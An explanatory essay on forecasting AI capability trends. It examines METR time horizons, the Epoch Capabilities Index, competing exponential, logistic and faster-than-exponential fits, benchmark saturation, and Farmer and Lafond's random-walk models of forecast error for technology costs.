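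A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR requires each task to be a coherent piece of work that people could not easily divide up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies between tasks of about that length. It always succeeds on about a third of them, always fails on another third and gives mixed results on the rest.

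A task can always be longer, so the time horizon has no upper bound. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it can keep doubling as long as METR can find suitable tasks.

### How the same progress can be linear and exponential

Some models have both an index score and a measured time horizon. Ho and colleagues used them to fit a conversion between the two:

*H* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58),

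where *H* is the 50% horizon in minutes and *C* the ability on their original scale. The fit accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

Suppose ability starts at *C*₀ and rises by 0.55 units a year, so that after *T* years *C* = *C*₀ + 0.55*T*. Putting this into the conversion gives

*H* = e^(3.69*C*₀ − 4.58) · e^(3.69 × 0.55*T*) = *H*₀ · 7.6^*T*.

The index gains the same amount every year, while the horizon multiplies by 7.6. Both describe the same models improving at the same pace. The table applies the conversion to four of these models.

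| Model | Index, original scale | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours |

METR directly measured horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, so the conversion works reasonably well within this range. Under Epoch AI's simpler rule for the published index, five points correspond to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

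The two measures are related by more than a fitted conversion, because METR's formula becomes the one that Ho and colleagues use if we write *C* for the logarithm of *h* and *D* for the logarithm of *t*. METR reports *h* itself, while Epoch AI's index reports *C*, a logarithm. Epoch AI could publish e^*C* instead. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but the new index would grow exponentially, by about 73% a year. Benchmark results can't show which version is the "true" scale of ability.

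One advantage of METR's scale is that hours of human work mean something outside the test. But equal multiples of human time may not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. It was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

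Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. Their results suggest that METR's graph may be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the exact task lengths on its axis.

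### What "5,000 times more capable" means

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, mentioned at the start, projects that models in 2030 will be able to complete tasks 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 can complete, with both measured at an 80% success rate. Calling the future models "5,000 times more capable" suggests a unit of ability that nobody has defined.

Other scales make the same projection look much smaller:

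- It is 12.3 doublings.
- With the conversion from Ho and colleagues, which they fitted to 50% horizons, it is 2.3 index units, a little over twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.
- With the slope of 0.6 from the worked example, it would raise the chance of success on a given task from 10% to 95%.

In 1999, Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed a general rule that usefulness is the logarithm of technology. Under this rule, known as Claasen's law, the exponential growth described by Moore's law brings users only linear gains.

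Even under this law, ratios of usefulness can mislead because they depend on the choice of unit. In a popular illustration, a computer has 128 megabytes of memory. The base-2 logarithm of 128 is 7, so the computer needs 16,384 megabytes, whose logarithm is 14, to become twice as useful. But if we count in kilobytes, the same computer starts at 17 and needs almost 17 million megabytes to reach 34. An improvement of one doubling is the same in either unit.

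Claasen's law is a rule of thumb, and there is no agreed unit of usefulness to test it with. It also leaves out thresholds. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes, and 5,000 times that is 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. An employer might find a model that can complete a two-month project very useful even if one limited to four-minute tasks is of little use. Anyone making a decision will usually learn more from the length and type of task a model can complete than from a multiple of "capability" or a number of index points.

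### What happens near a measure's ceiling

Saturation makes a benchmark score less precise well before the score reaches 100%. On a logistic curve, scores respond most to ability at 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. For ARC-AGI, one extra percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 index points when a model scores 50%, but to about 2.4 when it scores 98%. At that level, a few faulty questions can produce what looks like a major advance or a setback. Epoch AI therefore includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

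The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the longest task in a set limits how long a horizon the set can measure. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its set from 170 to 228, and the number that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). By March, the best models were already close to that limit. METR explained in a note that month that it had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and none longer than 30 hours. In the same note, METR examined how much the results depended on choices in the analysis, using Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, as the main example.

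| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| Standard method, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Changing a model's failures on very short tasks to successes lowered its 50% horizon, which seems absurd for a measure of ability. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower. This moves the 50% horizon towards longer tasks and the 80% horizon towards shorter ones. Once the failures were changed to successes, the curve became steeper, so the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. For recent models, using other reasonable curves lowered the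 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR has published about 15% of its tasks and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. Removing the public tasks changed most models' horizons little, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done well on RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are probably genuine. If so, a handful of tasks can add almost five hours to a model's horizon.

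The noise in task lengths comes from variation among the people who were timed. Four out of five attempts by skilled people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks look long partly because the people who tried them happened to be slow, so the longest tasks in the set probably take less time than METR recorded. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the data, observed how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

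The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 2.2, just over one doubling, which is small compared with the growth of the horizon since GPT-4. The difference matters more for a forecast because the errors are uneven across models. If a method overstated every model's horizon by the same factor, the trend line would move up and keep its slope. But the noise correction made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. Overstating only the newest models' horizons makes the end of the line too steep, and forecasters extrapolate from there.

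The trend's overall slope seems robust so far. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler reworked the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Counting them raised horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of METR's own corrections lowered them. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

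When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new set of METR measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

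Longer tasks extend the range that can be measured, but the scale may not keep the same meaning across that range. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI could turn flat or steep beyond the current range, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes. Converting scores from another measure into time horizons carries a similar risk. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that 80% horizons derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. However, those companies measured real research work, which differs from METR's tasks.

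### Which measures are worth extrapolating

A useful measure must leave room for scores above those of the best current models, and its tasks should resemble the work being forecast. Nguyen and Fithian add conditions for any measure that uses an outside scale, such as human time. Researchers must be able to measure that scale accurately, and it must mean the same thing for different tasks. It should also predict which tasks AI models fail, and a step of a given size should represent a similar gain in ability anywhere on the scale.

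Human time meets these conditions fairly well for METR's software tasks, but much less well elsewhere. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time a person needed had little to do with whether AI succeeded. One can still calculate a time horizon from such data and fit a trend to it, but a longer horizon would not reliably mean that models could handle harder questions.

The measure also has to stay comparable over time. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so old models' scores can shift slightly. Forecasters should take all their data from one version and keep a copy to check the forecast against later. They should also check whether developers have started training models specifically for the tests, which can raise scores faster than general ability.

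Several signs suggest that a measure has stopped working:

- The best models score above 90% on most of its tasks.
- Removing a few tasks changes the score of the newest model substantially.
- Reasonable methods of analysis agree about older models but disagree about the newest.
- Better results on some tasks lower the overall score.

Once a measure can no longer place models reliably, neither a flat curve nor a sudden jump is good evidence that AI progress has changed speed. It is safer to end the fitted series at the last model the measure could place reliably. A harder measure can extend the series if the two overlap long enough to show that they rank the same models in the same order and agree on the size of the gaps between them.

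## Choosing between an exponential and other curves

METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but several other curves fit the same data about as well. Analysts disagree about how steep the exponential is. Some argue that growth has begun to level off, and others that it is faster than exponential.

### The published doubling times

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR published the first estimate in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons and found they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to METR, an exponential fitted the data much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

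Progress seemed faster with later models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. It gave these doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
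|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The top row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused earlier results for the three oldest models instead of rerunning them.

In the other two rows, growth looks faster because the new task set made the trend line steeper. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, released 32 months apart, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old task set and 91-fold on the new one. METR attributes most such changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to its new testing software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different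 mix of difficulty.

Converting the table into doublings per year separates the effect of the starting date from that of the tasks. On the old tasks, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 raises the rate from 1.9 to 3.4 doublings a year. Switching to the new tasks raises it to 4.1. So about two thirds of the apparent speed-up comes from the later starting date, and one third comes from the new tasks and the smaller set of models that METR tested on them.

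In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements again and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is longer than 89 days and shorter than 131. The set of tasks had changed again, so the difference from January does not show that progress slowed during the year.

### How the starting date sets the answer

If progress sped up around 2024, a trend line fitted to data from 2019 onward averages the slower and faster periods, while one fitted to data from 2024 onward covers only the faster period.

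The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it will reach about 70 hours two years later, or nearly two working weeks. Doubling every 131 days would take it to about 250 hours, or six working weeks, and doubling every 89 days would take it to about 1,570 hours, or more than nine months of full-time work. All three forecasts assume exponential growth and rely on many of the same models.

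Starting a trend line early provides more data but assumes that the pace of GPT-2's time still matters, while starting it late follows the current pace more closely with fewer points. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 was based on six models. Using the revised data, the post estimated a doubling time of four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and three months for those from 2025 alone. It predicted that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, because it attributed the fast pace to a training method that companies could not keep expanding so quickly. METR's November figure does not yet show that return.

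The chosen success rate can also change the shape of the curve. In the 80% horizon, a commenter on the same post saw little growth after GPT-4, then a rapid rise, then a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. A trend line that started at the beginning of the rapid rise would be much steeper than one that started at o3.

People usually choose a starting date after seeing the chart, which makes it easy to pick the one that gives the most striking result. It is safer to use a date chosen for a reason unrelated to the chart, such as September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The bend in the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2024 is moderate independent evidence that the pace of progress changed.

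### The case for a slowdown

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They used METR's original results for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, each among the best when it came out. To these they fitted a logistic curve,

*h* = *γ* / (1 + e^(−(*δ*₁*d* + *δ*₂))),

where *h* is the horizon, *d* the release date and *γ* the ceiling. The other two parameters set the steepness and the date of the turning point. METR had also tried a logistic curve and found a turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues found one on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

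They also proposed an explanation. Developers first improved base models, mostly with more data and larger models. From late 2024 they also trained models to reason before answering. Ge and colleagues assumed that reasoning multiplies what the base model can do:

*h* = *γ*₁ · base · (1 + *γ*₂ · reasoning).

Here "base" and "reasoning" both depend on the release date, and "reasoning" is zero for models without reasoning training. When both parts follow logistic curves, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

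Ge and colleagues supported this model with a theorem about multiplying logistic curves whose turning points are evenly spaced. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. For example, suppose ability is the product of four components, each of which doubles every two years until it reaches its own turning point and soon stops growing. At first, ability doubles every 6 months. After the first component levels off, ability doubles every 8 months, then every 12, then every 24, and it stops growing after the fourth levels off. During each stage, the graph is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster could easily mistake it for an exponential that will continue.

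Under this model, exponential growth lasts only if new components keep arriving. Kurzweil's argument similarly depends on each new computing technology arriving on time. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's trend line as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue. They leave experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

The theorem does not explain a speed-up, though. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve always falls, so the doubling time of a product of such curves can only get longer, but METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. The fitted two-part model can allow for a speed-up because it adds reasoning as a new component partway through.

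### Testing the slowdown

The table gives the average squared error of each curve that Ge and colleagues compared. The square root of each error is roughly the curve's typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
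| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic appears to fit much better, but this comparison favours it. Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise squared error in the horizon in minutes, while METR minimised error in the horizon's logarithm. Measuring error in minutes gives the newest models far more weight. Missing GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% adds about 300. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss would count about fifty times as much as the other. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on a handful of models from 2025, when the supposed turning point occurred.

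The logistic also fits the points more closely than METR can measure them. It typically misses a point by 5 minutes, but METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The logistic is therefore probably fitting some of the noise in the measurements.

We can also test the curve against later models. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its turning point on 6 June. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point, which puts this one at about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the fit and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, but its interval included 200, so that result alone did not rule out the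 curve. Even the lowest of METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 320 minutes, so the single logistic had failed as a forecast within about three months of its last data point.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it departs from the exponential only after July 2026. METR's November doubling time shows no sign of a plateau, but a slowdown that began in the summer would barely change a line fitted over several years.

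Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They tested every curve on the same data used to fit it, and their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line. They called the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimised different things, and they wrote that the multiplication assumption still needed substantial work. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and mainly wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile. The failure of their simplest curve does not refute that point, because a logistic with a later turning point could also fit the newer models.

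### Why early data cannot fix a turning point

METR gives a similar reason for not using a logistic curve. While growth still looks exponential, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good argument against estimating a ceiling from such data, but a ceiling may still exist.

Three measurements are enough to show the problem. Suppose a quantity measures 10 at the start and 20 a year later. Exactly one logistic curve passes through these two points and a third measurement, *z*, taken at the end of the second year. Its ceiling is

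*K* = 1 / (0.1 − 0.0025*z*).

| Third measurement | Ceiling | What the fitted curve does |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 100 | turns after 2.7 years |
| 38 | 200 | turns after 3.9 years |
| 39 | 400 | turns after 5.1 years |
| 40 | none | grows exponentially forever |
| 41 | none | reaches infinity after 5.6 years |

If the true value is 40 and the instrument reads 10% low, the forecaster will expect a ceiling of 100. If it reads 2.5% high, the same formula gives growth that becomes infinite within six years. Time horizon measurements are much less precise. METR's revised interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

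More measurements help mainly once some come from the part where the curve visibly bends. Nobody has an independent figure for the time horizon's ceiling, whereas population provides one for internet use.

Epidemics raise the same difficulty, even though scientists understand fairly well what makes them slow down. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The Turning Point and End of an Expanding Epidemic Cannot Be Precisely Forecast*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 data. Forecasts were reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths spread apart very quickly. When the growth of new infections fell, they could not tell when the peak would come, or even whether the lockdown was strict enough to produce one. The problem remained even with error-free artificial data. They concluded that forecasters should give probabilities for different outcomes rather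 than a single date.

### Faster-than-exponential curves

Curves that keep getting steeper on a logarithmic scale are also hard to distinguish from an exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four curves for ability to METR's revised data, measuring ability on a scale like the logarithm of the horizon. In the first, ability rises in a straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially. In the second, a quadratic, ability follows a parabola that bends upwards. The third, a power law, could have bent either way, but its best fit also bends upwards. In the fourth, ability levels off.

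All four curves fitted about equally well. Moss calculated when each would reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The post connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's forecasts of automated coding. The table gives the average dates.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
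| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The exponential had a doubling time of 4.3 months. METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, but this is weaker evidence for an exponential than many readers would assume, because a high R² cannot exclude other curves that also fit closely. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour a straight line or a power law that bends only slightly upwards. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though a single smooth curve fitted the change of pace before 2025 poorly.

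Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The analysis started with a range of plausible dates. METR's measurements hardly changed that range, so any date the analysis gave would have reflected the starting assumptions and not the measurements.

Many faster-than-exponential forecasts assume that each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings would take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + ... = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The horizon would then be infinite, whether it started at one minute or one day. If each doubling took 5% less time, this would take 80 months. The date depends largely on the percentage, which forecasters have to estimate from a few doublings whose lengths are uncertain.

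*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve for the 80% horizon. When GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), an online discussion, pointed out that the curve reached 4 hours by the end of the year. That would have required more than three doublings in under five months, and actual growth was slower. The METR researcher who replied to Moss put Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about 42 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only a little over an hour in February 2026.

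Naam calculated in November 2026 that the scenario's horizons were more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google had measured on their own research work. This comparison is partly a test of how horizons are measured, as well as of the curve.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, used METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that this effect had arrived five months earlier than in the scenario. That is evidence for the mechanism that could make growth faster than exponential, but it does not make the curve's forecast for 2025 more accurate or show how quickly doubling times will shrink.

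Measuring ability by task length can also make a curve steepen. If some range of longer tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, like the 2-to-30-minute tasks that Nguyen and Fithian examined, a modest gain in ability could let a model complete tasks across the whole range, and its horizon would jump even if its ability was growing steadily. Before fitting a faster-than-exponential curve, a forecaster should therefore check whether difficulty rises evenly with task length where the horizon seems to accelerate.

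### Comparing the curves on later data

The following procedure treats all of these curves alike.

1. **Fix the data first.** Use results from one version of the tasks, and decide which models count as frontier models before looking at the fit. Choose two or three starting dates and report the results for all of them.
2. **Fit the logarithm of the horizon.** Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to their size, so a twofold error should count the same at 5 minutes as at 5 hours. Give less weight to models with wide intervals. Fit every curve this way, including the logistic.
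3. **Start with a small set of curves.** A reasonable set is a straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic and a logistic. The straight line has two parameters and the others have three or four, so they will almost always fit past data at least as well.
4. **Hold back the latest models.** Fit each curve to models released before a cut-off date and forecast the later ones. Repeat this with several cut-offs, and make the gap between the cut-off and the forecast as long as the one that matters for the decision.
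5. **Count the error in doublings.** A forecast of 2 hours for a model that turns out to have an 8-hour horizon misses by two doublings. Compare each curve with the simplest alternative, which is to continue the straight line.
6. **Keep every curve that does about equally well.** A small advantage over a few models is weak evidence, especially for a curve with more parameters.

A test of a curve's forecasts should hold back data by date. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. That is a good test of how to estimate a horizon, and their more flexible formula did better on it than METR's. But they fitted the formulas to results from every model, so the test does not show which curve will predict future models. Moss's comparison has the same limitation, because it holds back individual results rather than the most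 recent period.

The held-back period also has to be long enough for the curves to separate. Claude Opus 4.6 was released about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes. Extrapolating from that figure with doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days gives forecasts of 6.9, 7.8 and 9.4 hours for the new model. METR's estimates ranged from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 2.2. All three forecasts fall within that range, so the result could not show which rate was right. The 196-day and 89-day forecasts take about six months to differ by a factor of 2.2, and the 131-day and 89-day forecasts take more than ten months.

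## Calculating how far off a forecast may be

Even a forecaster who picks the right curve can be far off, because the growth rate is estimated from past data and future growth will vary from year to year. AI has a short record for judging how large these errors can be, but many other technologies have decades of cost data. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used these data in *How predictable is technological progress?* to calculate how quickly forecasting errors grow, then checked the result against thousands of forecasts.

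They studied falling costs because cost is easy to compare across technologies. The same mathematics applies to a growing quantity, with the sign of the trend reversed.

### Cost as a random walk with drift

Let *y*ₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. If the cost fell by exactly the same percentage every year, *y* would follow a straight line. Farmer and Lafond add an element of chance:

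*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is the drift (the average yearly change in the logarithm), and *n*ₜ is that year's random shock. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of *K*, the technology's volatility. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

Most earlier researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated departures from it as temporary. Suppose a shortage of raw materials pushes the cost 20% above the line. They would expect next year's cost to be close to the line again. In a random walk, next year's change starts from the higher cost, so the extra 20% remains until other shocks offset it. After *τ* years, the cost has departed from its expected path by the sum of *τ* shocks. Because some are positive and some negative, the typical size of this sum is *K*√*τ*, not *Kτ*, where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock.

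The two methods also start their forecasts from different points. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) started from a fitted line. Solar power had recently become more expensive, so its forecast began with a sudden drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead, and found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

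### The error formula

To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of *y* and add *τ* times the average of the past *m* yearly changes. The error then has two parts:

error = *τ* × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of *τ* future shocks

The average of *m* past changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Multiplying a mistake in the drift by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*², so the first part contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The future shocks contribute *K*²*τ*. The two parts are independent, so we can add their variances:

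variance of the error = *K*² · *A*, where *A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The typical error is therefore *K*√*A*. A longer record reduces the *τ*²/*m* term but not the *τ* term, because future shocks would be unpredictable even if the drift were known exactly. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than future shocks do.

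The table gives √*A*, the typical error as a multiple of the volatility.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

The volatility is also an estimate, and a short record can make a technology look steadier than it is. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's *t* distribution, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when data are scarce. With 5 past changes, a 95% range extends 2.78 typical errors on either side of the forecast. This falls to 2.10 with 19 changes and 1.96 with a very long record.

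### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only the data up to some past date and then compared with what followed. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the five latest yearly changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could combine the errors from steady and erratic technologies.

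The errors grew with *τ* roughly as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The likely reason is autocorrelation, meaning that the shocks in neighbouring years resemble each other. A year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another, so the shocks cancel less often than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond changed the model to

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *μ* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁

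where the *v* terms are independent and *θ* sets how much of last year's shock carries over. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones closely at almost every distance from 1 to 20 years, and their overall distribution also fitted. For long forecasts from long records, this value widens the range by about 38% on a logarithmic scale.

The fit is good partly because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match these same errors. The average of the values they measured for individual technologies was 0.25, which fitted significantly worse. Still, a single number had to fit the errors at 20 different distances, and it could easily have failed to.

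The 6,391 forecasts also provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because many cover overlapping years and long records produce far more of them than short ones. Under Farmer and Lafond's counting rule, the 79-year record for American milk supplies 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the total. They allowed for the overlaps by comparing their results with simulated data that had the same structure, and found much the same pattern when they gave every technology equal weight. But 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic hardware.

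Dropping the other 13 technologies limits the conclusion more seriously. These include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil and petrol, whose prices showed no clear trend. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Their results therefore show how far off forecasts tend to be for technologies that improved over the whole period, but are weaker evidence about whether a technology that is improving now will keep improving.

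Some of the 53 technologies changed pace, and the hindcast errors reflect those changes. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. When forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Among the improving technologies, the faster ones were also more volatile, so a steep trend is not a sign of a dependable one. The cost of milk fell about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. A straight line relating volatility to the speed of improvement accounted for 87% of the variation. Farmer and Lafond had not expected this and could only suggest explanations, such as a trade-off between risk and return in technology investment.

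### Using production instead of time

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship, called Wright's law or the experience curve, suggests that costs fall because manufacturers gain experience. Nagy and colleagues tested it on 62 technologies against a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They also tried a formula that combined both laws, but removed it from the comparison because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well.

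Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison for 51 technologies using the random-walk approach. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production.

Forecasting a technology's cost from its cumulative production usually gives similar results to forecasting it from time, because production usually grows exponentially. Solar panels, for example, became 23% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grew steadily enough that their cost also fell by a nearly constant percentage each year. When cumulative production grows at an exactly constant rate, the two methods give identical forecasts and have identical error formulas.

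The laws give different forecasts when production departs from its trend, for instance because a government subsidises a technology or demand collapses. Using Wright's law then requires a separate forecast of production. It also requires assuming that production is a cause of the lower costs, which Lafond and colleagues say nobody has established. Lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

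Statistical forecasts of this kind have also done well against expert judgement. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared both with the actual costs of energy technologies in 2019. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the statistical ranges were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and the central statistical forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress. Because forecasts for different technologies can be wrong in the same direction, a forecaster who combines several technologies should not expect the errors to cancel.

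### A worked example with hard disks

Farmer and Lafond had 20 years of hard disk costs, which give 19 yearly changes. The drift was −0.58, so storage costs fell by 44% in an average year. The volatility was 0.32.

For a forecast five years ahead, ignoring autocorrelation:

1. The expected change in the logarithm is 5 × 0.58 = 2.9. Since e^2.9 is about 18, the median forecast is an 18-fold fall in cost.
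2. *A* = 5 + 25/19 = 6.32, and its square root is 2.51.
3. The typical error is 0.32 × 2.51 = 0.80.
4. For 19 past changes, the 95% range extends 2.10 × 0.80 = 1.69 either side of 2.9, from 1.21 to 4.59.
5. Converting back from logarithms gives a fall of between about 3-fold and 98-fold.

Applying the same steps to a ten-year forecast gives a median fall of 330-fold and a range from about 24-fold to 4,600-fold. With Farmer and Lafond's autocorrelation of 0.63, the ten-year range widens to between 10-fold and 11,000-fold.

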